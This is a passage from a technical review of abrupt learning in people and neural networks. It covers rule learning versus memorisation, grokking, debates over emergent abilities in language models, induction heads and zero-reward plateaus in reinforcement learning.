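The transformers showed the same result more clearly. Except at α = 1, nearly all reached about 100% on their training items. On new images, those trained with an α of 0 scored 100%, while those trained with an α above 1 scored about 10%. An observer who saw only the training curves could not have told these networks apart. The same problem arises when two different goals would lead a model to behave identically in training.

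Knowing the training data helps distinguish rule learning from memorisation more at the extremes than in between. If every image appears only once, memory cannot produce a high score, but at α = 1 some transformers learned the rule and others memorised. Across all the mixes, 27% of the transformers relied on the rule and 67% on memory. The other 7% did slightly better than chance on both tests, because they had memorised some images and otherwise picked a digit from the sequence at random. Only 4% of people did well on both tests.

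Networks without attention learned the training items as well as the transformers did but did not learn to apply the rule to new ones, so the similarity to people does not extend to neural networks in general.

### A switch between data mixes is not a jump over time

People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, though this agreement is approximate because the researchers tested people at only four values of α. The amount of training also differed greatly. Each transformer was trained on 640,000 sequences drawn from a fixed set of images, so even at α = 0 it was shown each image many times, while people saw each image once.

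The switch appears across different learners trained on different data, so it does not show that any one of them improved abruptly during training. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compared people mainly by their scores after training, which leaves open whether a person found the three-step rule suddenly.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found both kinds of sharp change in one small transformer and explained how they are related. The network was given a sequence of 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a repeat of one item, and had to give the repeated item's label. It memorised the items' labels when the training set contained far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to look up the label in the sequence when the set contained far more. Near 10,000, networks with different random starts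 did one or the other, and rarely anything in between. Accuracy on new items also rose abruptly from chance to perfect within a single successful training run.

Their explanation is a race between two largely separate parts of the network. One memorises labels. The other looks them up, and two numbers describe its progress: β, how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w, how strongly the output follows the label found there. Early in training, these numbers change at the following speeds:

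speed of w = (c₁ / N) × (e^β − c₂ × w)

speed of β = (c₁ / N) × w × e^β

N is the number of items in the sequence. The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, so it starts at 0.5 and falls as that part improves. The quantity c₂ also depends on the memorising part and lies between 0 and 1.

Growth is slow at first because N is large, but w and β speed each other up, much as the colour weight and gate did in the dot network. With 100 items, the matching item starts with 1% of the attention. If c₁ and c₂ both stay at 0.5, then according to the equations it still has only about 7% after 95% of the wait, and runaway growth follows in the remaining 5%.

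The same equations explain why the outcome depends on the size of the training set. If the network memorises every item first, c₁ falls to zero and the look-up part stops learning. A larger training set takes longer to memorise, so the look-up part has time to finish learning. The time it needs depends very strongly on the starting values of w and β, so chance decides the outcome when memorising and learning to look up take about the same time.

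Nguyen and Reddy's network could still memorise its training set after it had learned the rule. This rules out the simpler explanation that networks learn the rule because they have no room to memorise so many items.

### How a transformer looks up the answer

To see how a transformer applied the three-step rule, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield examined its attention. They found an induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what went with it. Their network had two layers, which together handled the sequence "cat, 8, dog, 1, …, cat" as follows:

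1. In the first layer, each position draws on the one three places before it. The position holding the digit 1 therefore also comes to hold information about the cat.
2. In the second layer, the final cat searches for a position that holds information about a cat, and finds the digit 1.
3. The network copies that digit to the final position and gives it as the answer.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the image shows, so it works for images the network has never seen. In ordinary text, the first layer usually draws on the position immediately before. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads appear abruptly when language models train.

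In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) studied how this mechanism forms in a similar network. Accuracy on new items first rose slowly and then jumped to 100%. During the slow rise, the network learned to choose one of the labels in the sequence at random. With eight of 32 possible labels present, this raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%.

Reddy tracked four progress measures. Two describe the induction head itself: attention to the preceding item in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second. These changed only when accuracy jumped, so they would have given an observer little warning. The other two rose earlier, but they reflected the cruder strategy of picking a label from the sequence. One of them, the share of answers that match some label in the sequence, can be measured without looking inside the network.

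The crude strategy seems to help the network reach the full strategy. Reddy removed its advantage by including every possible label in each sequence, so that picking one of them at random was no better than guessing. Only two of six networks then learned the rule, while the others improved slowly and got stuck at a worse solution. In a simplified model, the output layer learns to tell labels apart during the slow phase. Improvements in the two attention layers then start to reduce the loss, and each makes the other more useful. Partial success can therefore be a step towards a sudden improvement, even when it relies on a different method from the one that eventually succeeds.

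### What people look at when they use the rule

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used mouse movements to track people's attention, because researchers cannot read it from a table of weights as they can with a transformer. They trained 40 people in the laboratory, half with an α of 0 and half with an α of 2. In the tests, they blurred the screen and let people move a small clear window over it with the mouse.

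On tests with new images, people in the varied group typically looked at the central image, then its copy in the ring, then the digit three steps on. Their window reached the copy on 84.5% of trials and the correct digit on 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% in the repetitive group.

These paths show that people used the two pieces of information that the rule requires. They are weaker evidence for something like an induction head in the brain, because anyone who applied the rule to a blurred screen would have to find the image and then the digit. The order also differs, since the transformer links every image with its digit all at once and then searches for the match, whereas people found the match first and worked out only the digit they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield caution against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

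### The order of training

Repetitive training favoured memory and varied training favoured the rule, so the researchers combined them. Half the trials used an α of 0 and half an α of 2, in shuffled order. With this mix, about 62% of transformers and 34% of people did well on both the new-image and the memory tests, which shows that one learner can use both strategies.

The researchers then kept this mixture but changed the order. One group of 50 people had 60 varied trials followed by 60 repetitive ones, and another group of 50 had the reverse. People who started with varied images did better on new images, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. The two groups did equally well on the memory test. Starting with repeated images seems to make the rule harder to find later. But the effect was moderate, and two further groups who alternated between varied and repetitive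 blocks did not differ significantly from either of the first two.

Transformers did not benefit from either order. Those that started with varied images learned the rule, then lost it as they memorised the repeated images in the second half. Those that started with repeated images memorised them, then forgot them as they learned the rule. The loss of the rule is surprising because the rule still gave the right answer on every repetitive trial and the network had few errors to correct.

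Other transformers lose the rule even when their data doesn't change. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* found that in long training runs a hybrid of memory and look-up can replace the original look-up strategy. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced such a loss by regularising the attention weights more heavily than the rest of the network. The look-up part then shrank as the memorising part gradually took over, which is the reverse of grokking. A model that can apply a rule at one checkpoint may therefore fail to apply it at a later one.

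It is doubtful that the effect of example order distinguishes people from networks in general. The transformers in this comparison started from random weights, while the people were adults who had been learning rules all their lives. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, gave some transformers a comparable advantage by first training them on many different rule tasks. Transformers without this earlier training learned a new category rule better when the examples came in random order. Like people, those with it learned better when the examples of one category came before those of the other.

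Russin and colleagues had used this grouped order throughout the earlier training, which may partly explain why the networks did better with it. But large language models that they tested without further training also did better with grouped examples, on a task that required combining two rules.

People can also overwrite what they have learned. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one rule task, then a second, and then tested them on the first again. When the tasks were similar, people and networks learned the second faster but did worse on returning to the first.

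### From simple rules to complex ones

A learner can also reach the full rule through a simpler one that is only partly right. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The eight bees covered every combination of two wing lengths, two body patterns and two numbers of legs. People saw all eight in each of 48 blocks and got feedback on every answer. A rule that used one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong.

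Suppose a bee is good if it has at least two of three features: short wings, stripes and six legs. Someone who looks only at the wings will classify six of the eight possible bees correctly. To get the other two right, they must also look at the pattern and legs.

Rubruck and colleagues measured complexity by sensitivity, the number of features that would each change the answer if switched alone. For the rule "short wings are good", the sensitivity is 1 for every bee, because only the wings matter. For the two-out-of-three rule, it is 0 for a bee with all three features or none and 2 for any other bee, for an average of 1.5.

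Both people and a small network with 20 hidden units learned the bees that fit the simple rules sooner than the exceptions. The sensitivity of their answers also rose during training. The researchers then hid one of a bee's features from 20 people who had mastered one of the harder problems. Those who had relied on a particular feature while learning tended to rely on it again. The early rule therefore still influenced people's behaviour after they had learned the complete one.

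These results show the order in which people learn the rules, but not whether they jump from one rule to the next. Measuring sensitivity requires knowing how a person would classify all eight bees at a given moment, and a single answer doesn't show that. Rubruck and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's choices. In this statistical model, a person is always in one of a few states, each with its own probability of calling each bee good, and moves between them. Even if someone's probability of a correct answer rose steadily from 50% to 95%, the model would represent the change as one or more steps. The published curves don't show whether individual learning was abrupt either, because they are averages over people and, for the network, over 1,000 training runs.

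### Learning one part of a rule before the other

Some rules consist of parts that a learner can discover separately. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) asked people to drag a cartoon pirate to the place indicated by a shape, which could be any of five shapes in any of five colours. For example, the colour might determine the horizontal position and the shape the vertical position. In each of 14 blocks, people learned nine of the 25 combinations with feedback and then were tested on the other 16 without it.

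A person who knows what red means and what a crab means can place a red crab without having seen one. Of the people who had learned the training places well, 72% generalised in this way in the second half of the experiment. Only 11% of standard neural networks did, although all the networks had learned the training places. Many different formulas fit the nine training places, and most give wrong answers for the other 16.

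The order of examples also mattered in the left–right and up–down version. When people saw all the examples of one dimension together, 47 of 58 generalised, compared with 36 of 60 when the same examples came in random order. Standard networks almost never generalised with either order. Dekker and colleagues then added gates that opened between an input and an output that tended to change together. Most of these networks generalised, and on average they did better with grouped examples, which suggests that grouping helps a learner isolate one part of the rule at a time.

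Dekker and colleagues looked for such partial learning in people by searching for stages in which someone, for example, placed the pirate correctly from left to right but at random heights. Models that included a stage with only one dimension learned best described 277 of 478 people, compared with 75 of 478 simulated learners who improved equally fast but on both dimensions together. Curves fitted separately to the two dimensions also had different midpoints, although the median gap was only 10 trials.

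This is evidence that many people learned the two parts at different times. It is weaker evidence that they learned either part suddenly, because the models, like the model of the bee task, allowed only switches between stages. But a comparison across the whole group favoured a direct switch from random placement to using both dimensions. If people learn the parts separately, a person's total score could rise in two steps, or look smooth if the steps are close together.

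### Do people grok?

Grokking networks generalise long after they master their training items. In the closest comparisons, researchers have not found this delay in people. Dekker and colleagues tested people on new combinations after each block. Among those who generalised, they found no sign that improvement on the new combinations lagged behind improvement on the training combinations.

Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, compared people with six types of image-recognition network. Both learned three categories of artificial 3D objects from 36 pictures, which they saw six times. After each round, the researchers tested them on 51 new pictures. The networks had already trained on a large collection of everyday images, to make up for some of the experience that adults have.

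The researchers defined generalisation lag as the average gap between accuracy on training pictures and new ones, over the rounds in which the learner was improving. The gap was 0.2 percentage points in people and ranged from 6.3 to 23.1 points across the types of network. A large gap does not necessarily mean poor generalisation. The newer networks averaged 83% on new pictures at their best, while people reached 75%.

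The human figure comes from only seven people. Huber and colleagues tested 12 but excluded those who showed no clear learning or who began above chance. The order of testing also favours a small gap, because a person's training score for a round includes answers given before they had learned from that round's feedback, while the test on new pictures came after all of it. The objects were grouped by overall resemblance, so there was no short rule to discover.

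More importantly, people still got about a fifth of the training pictures wrong in the last round. Grokking starts only after the training examples have been learned, so the experiment could not have shown whether people would grok.

In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's task, the group with the most repetitive training did well on familiar images but scored only 17% on new ones, as a network does before it groks. Training ended there, so this group is not a test of whether people grok. The people who moved from repetitive to varied images are not a test either, because they could no longer answer from memory and had to learn from new errors.

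There is therefore no good evidence yet that people grok in the strict sense. The most promising people to study may be the 28% of Dekker and colleagues' participants who learned the training places but did not generalise. They had only 14 blocks, so they made far fewer passes through their training items than the networks that grokked.

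## Language models: smooth average loss and sudden new abilities

Language models learn many skills at once, and developers usually track them all with one number, the average loss. It falls smoothly during training and as models get larger, but scores on particular tasks can improve much less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

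Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. Because this definition compares different models, a jump between model sizes doesn't show that any one model learned suddenly during training. Sudden learning within a model can also occur without a jump between sizes.

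A strict score can make a model's steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and an average can hide sudden changes that did occur.

### How a strict score creates a jump

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the answer to a test question is 20 tokens long, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on whole answers is p^20:

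| Accuracy per token | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 barely changes the score, even though it is a slightly larger gain than going from 0.90 to 0.99. The weakest model gets only about one answer in 1,250 right, so it would probably score 0% on a test of 100 questions.

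Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect explains many reported emergent abilities. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but the improvement looked smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer). When they added more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

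Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on it appeared under one of two scores. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other counts a multiple-choice answer as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Jumps in the multiple-choice scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared when the researchers switched to a score based on the probability of the correct option. They also produced jumps deliberately, through their choice of score. For example, the error of a network that reconstructed images fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off jumped.

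The three-digit addition results fit this explanation. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit rises at a rate of 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and 44 points between the last two, so it no longer appears to accelerate.

Such a jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. In a task with 20 essential steps, a model that gets 99% of tokens right is far more useful, or more dangerous, than one that gets 90% right. The objection is that an observer with a finer score could have predicted the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

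### Replies to the objection

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance is a good measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results with extra test questions on a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Wei and colleagues had already found some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, in which performance jumped even when answers could earn partial credit.

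New experiments provide stronger evidence for sudden gains. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On two collections of exam questions, performance jumped even when they scored the probability of the correct option. Performance stayed near chance until the average pretraining loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for every model size, and then rose. Larger models may therefore gain these abilities because they reach a lower loss. But a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss can still be gradual over training time, because loss falls slowly late in training.

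The average loss is also an imperfect guide to abilities. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) but differed greatly in what they could do.

Gu and colleagues found jumps in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and varied the model size and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. These jumps again appear between models rather than during the training of a single model.

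Sun and Wang reached the opposite conclusion after examining 5,755 publicly ranked models on twelve benchmarks. Scores did not rise sharply with model size on any of them. But their curves pool models from many families. If different families acquire an ability at different sizes, pooling can smooth out the jumps, as averaging over human learners does.

### How an average hides a jump

A language model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, and is measured in nats. If the loss falls by 5 nats, that probability rises about 150-fold, for example from 0.5% to 74%. If a model suddenly learns a skill that lowers the loss by this much on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats, which is too small to notice on a plot.

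Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many such jumps. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of skill number k follows a power law:

frequency of skill k ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

If every skill cuts the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it matters, the removable loss left after the network has learned n skills is approximately proportional to n^(−α). Each new skill is rarer than the one before, so learning it causes a smaller drop in the average loss, and together these drops form a smooth curve.

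Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 small tasks. Each input identified a task and included 100 digits, each a one or a zero. The network had to decide whether the number of ones in three of the positions was odd or even, with a different set of three positions for each task. With α set to 0.4, the first task was about 630 times as common as the hundredth. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly.

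The same happened when they compared networks with 10 to 500 hidden units. Networks below a certain size failed to learn a given task and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss still fell smoothly with size. This experiment shows both kinds of jump, but only because its designers made the tasks separate.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in the Pythia models, a public family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. That suggestion makes the theory hard to refute, since any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small jumps. They acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size,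 so they note that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

To look for the skills directly, they grouped 10,000 tokens in the smallest model by how each token's loss depended on the weights. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of 1.24 on a log–log plot. The theory predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is a weak test.

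*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law for the frequency of subtasks from a more basic model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many of these subtasks gradually and in parallel. We therefore can't tell from a power law in the average loss whether networks learn individual skills suddenly.

### The appearance of induction heads

One sudden change in language models is large enough to show in the average loss. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during pretraining and found a small bump in the loss curve when induction heads formed.

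To identify these heads, they gave the models the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row and looked for heads that copied the second run from the first. Because the tokens were random, nothing the models had memorised about language could help predict them.

To measure the effect on ordinary text, they used this score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

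A model that uses earlier text well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative. Subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the model's general improvement and leaves the gain from the extra text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this score improved sharply when the models had been trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is also when the induction heads formed. The bump is probably visible because names and phrases recur throughout ordinary text, so induction heads help predict many tokens at once.

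Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the models' architecture. Models with only one layer, which have no earlier layer to carry out the first step of an induction head, never showed the jump. When the researchers built that step into the attention calculation, one-layer models improved at in-context learning, and the jump came earlier in deeper models. Removing the induction heads from small models after training also greatly reduced in-context learning. These results are strong evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

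The change was not very abrupt relative to the delay before it. The period lasted 2.5 billion tokens, up to two-thirds as long as the roughly 3.75 billion tokens of training before its midpoint. It is short only compared with a full training run. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a period of that length would be less than 1% of their training, and someone who tested them every 10 billion tokens could miss it.

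The parts of the mechanism may also develop more slowly than the loss falls. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in small transformers that had to copy a label from earlier in a sequence. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that many heads in these experiments developed gradually and their contributions were largely additive.

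Angelica Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with grammar. In models that fill in missing words, the loss dropped sharply as attention began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. Scores on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this type of attention, the improvement came later, which suggests that the models needed it.

### Splitting the loss

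Most new skills don't leave a visible bump in the average loss, so researchers have looked for them by dividing the loss into parts. The simplest way is to plot a separate curve for each token and group tokens whose curves have the same shape. This can fail if a token depends on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved.

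A network with a million weights can move in a million independent directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues picked a few dozen in which the slope of the loss changed fastest. Between two checkpoints, the change in a token's loss is then approximately

sum over directions of (slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it)

They added a correction for curvature and summed the changes over training. This gave each token one curve for each direction. For every direction, they then grouped tokens with similar curves.

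They first tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, where the skills are known. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When they grouped digits by the ordinary loss, at most 51% of the digits in any group needed a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of the digits in one group did. About 36% of the groups based on the split loss also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss.

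The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it produces many sets of groups and the 97% is the best result from any of them. Splitting by individual weights, an older method that also produces many curves, reached 79%. The definition of a breakthrough is also generous, because every curve, even one that is only noise, has a point of greatest acceleration. Harris found the same problem when searching the rats' records for the biggest change.

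Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a language model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. In one group, "to" or "from" followed the first clause of a sentence. Each group's loss changed suddenly along one direction while its total loss stayed smooth.

A hidden breakthrough of this kind therefore does not necessarily give the model a sudden new ability. Loss can drop along one direction while changing more slowly along others, so predictions for the same tokens improve gradually. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models.

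### Word statistics in a small model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for sudden changes in the text that a model writes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, from five random starts. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

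The loss fell smoothly, but the words changed more quickly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong split the text into 21-word stretches, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare events that occur independently and lower for evenly spaced ones. For correct words it started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this reversal, and kinks in their statistics around epochs 230 to 250, as a phase transition.

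A simpler explanation for the reversal is rising accuracy. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1 − q for correct words and, by the same calculation, q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Any model that learns to spell would show this reversal, even if it learned gradually.

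This would not explain the kinks, but the measures are less independent than they seem, because they all depend on which words count as correct. A word counts only if all its letters are right, which is the kind of strict scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Growth in the variety of correct words sped up from about epoch 250 to epoch 400, which is not very abrupt after a delay of similar length. Because the study used only one size of model, it could not test for a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

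### Chance and model size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for jumps between model sizes. Models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random starts, can fall into two groups, those that learn a task and those that fail. The share that succeeds may rise smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only whether that model learned the task.

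Suppose the probability of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that all the failures will come at the smaller sizes and all the successes at the larger ones. The plot would then show a single jump from failure to success, although nothing special happens at that size.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on tasks such as adding long numbers. They also retrained part of two existing language models from 80 random starts. Berti and colleagues report that the models still split into successful and unsuccessful groups when measured with a continuous score based on the loss, so strict scoring had not caused the split. The most common result changed suddenly with model size, while the share of successful models and their average accuracy rose smoothly.

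*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this to training time. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed. If larger models tend to learn these patterns earlier, more of them will have the ability when training ends, which will look like an effect of size.

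Gaps between model sizes can also make improvements look more sudden than they are. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so an ability that grows steadily with size could seem to appear all at once in the largest model.

### Testing whether a jump is real

Researchers can distinguish a scoring artefact from a sudden change during training by asking what each would predict:

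| Test | If the score creates the jump | If the model changes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Score the probability of the correct answer, item by item | The rise becomes gradual | Many items still improve steeply |
| Add many more test items | Early scores are slightly above chance and rising | Early scores stay at chance |
| Test more checkpoints | The probability rises gradually between the old ones | The probability still jumps between neighbouring checkpoints |
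| Change or block the suspected mechanism | The jump stays where it was | The jump moves or disappears |

The first test needs a separate curve for each item and each run, because averaging over items or runs could hide real jumps. It also needs several runs, since a steep curve in a single run may be noise.

The last test gives the strongest evidence, but researchers must know what mechanism to look for. Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture is the best example of this test in language models. David Krakauer and colleagues argue that an accuracy curve, whatever its shape, cannot establish that an ability is emergent without evidence of a matching reorganisation inside the model. Berti and colleagues note that, by that standard, most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

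## Reinforcement learning: long failure followed by rapid success

In pretraining, a language model can learn from every token, because each one shows how far off its prediction was. Reinforcement learning often gives it much less to learn from. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always fails learns nothing about what to change, so its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply once it begins to succeed.

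### Programming an imaginary factory

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. Robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory, which must accept or reject each one. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot according to the colour in front. The researchers invented a new programming language for these factories, so models could not have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In the main set of 742 training problems, the model had to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

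Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that at first solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. The model earned a reward only if its program handled every test tape correctly, and training with this reward alone failed. They therefore began with a warm-up in which the reward was the share of test tapes handled correctly. This partial reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or roughly 346,000 attempts, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

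In a second task, the model wrote programs that calculated the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon at a given time. It could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70%. Sun and colleagues do not report how long the rise took in either task, but the second run lasted only 300 steps, so its rise took at most about half as long as the plateau.

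The success rate of Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, also jumped on the factory problems. In one run on a related set of problems, the success rate collapsed when training continued after the jump. Sun and colleagues recommend stabilising the training or stopping it early, but do not identify the cause of the collapse.

Other training aids had mixed results. Reusing the model's earlier successes made the jump happen earlier but slowed improvement afterwards. Showing the model which tests it had failed also led to an earlier jump but made training less stable. Practice on a related set of pattern-matching problems could replace the warm-up, but practice on equally hard problems about comparing binary numbers could not. When the task was to put colours at the front of the tape, the success rate stayed at zero even with the partial reward.

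Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but unlike the addition networks, this model was still failing its training problems throughout the plateau.

### Why failure prolongs itself

Sun and colleagues used a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

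Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the update from that problem is exactly zero, as *POPE* (2026) points out.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the share of problems with at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. Sun and colleagues used 48 problems per step:

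| Chance of success per attempt | Problems with at least one success | Number per step of 48 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.08 (one every 13 steps) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 39 |

Each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from, which leads to further improvement. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it has almost nothing to learn from, while at 1 in 10 it can learn from about 500 times as many problems.

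In reinforcement learning, the plateau can be real and not just an effect of strict scoring, because the strict score is also the training signal. If every attempt fails, the model is not improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model to succeed even once, so a longer run would not have helped.

A success rate just above zero, however, can grow a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and still look flat on an ordinary plot. The success rate may have been growing this way during some of the 450 steps before the factory jump, and plotting it on a logarithmic axis would show whether it was.

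Occasional success does not guarantee learning either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies hard problems on which models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keep earning some reward but never improve.

### How short problems prepare long ones

Adding easier problems can end a plateau at zero reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. The model initially solved none of the networks with ten branches of ten points each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, nor did three methods meant to make better use of rare rewards or to vary the model's attempts. The model learned to solve these networks when training also included an equal number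 of smaller ones, with five branches of five points each. A model trained only on the smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones.

Easier problems help only if they require the same procedure as the hard ones. When training included two-branch networks, the model often checked only two branches before answering. When branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search.

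Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of how this works. Their model gets a starting state and a list of L operations, which it must apply in order. It already knows how to carry out each operation, but its attention has to learn which one comes next. It earns a reward only if the final state is right. Let Δ be the probability it gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one, and d the number of possible states. Then, approximately,

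success rate = 1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δ^L

strength of the training signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The 1/d is the chance of a lucky guess. The table leaves it out and shows Δ^L:

| Δ | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

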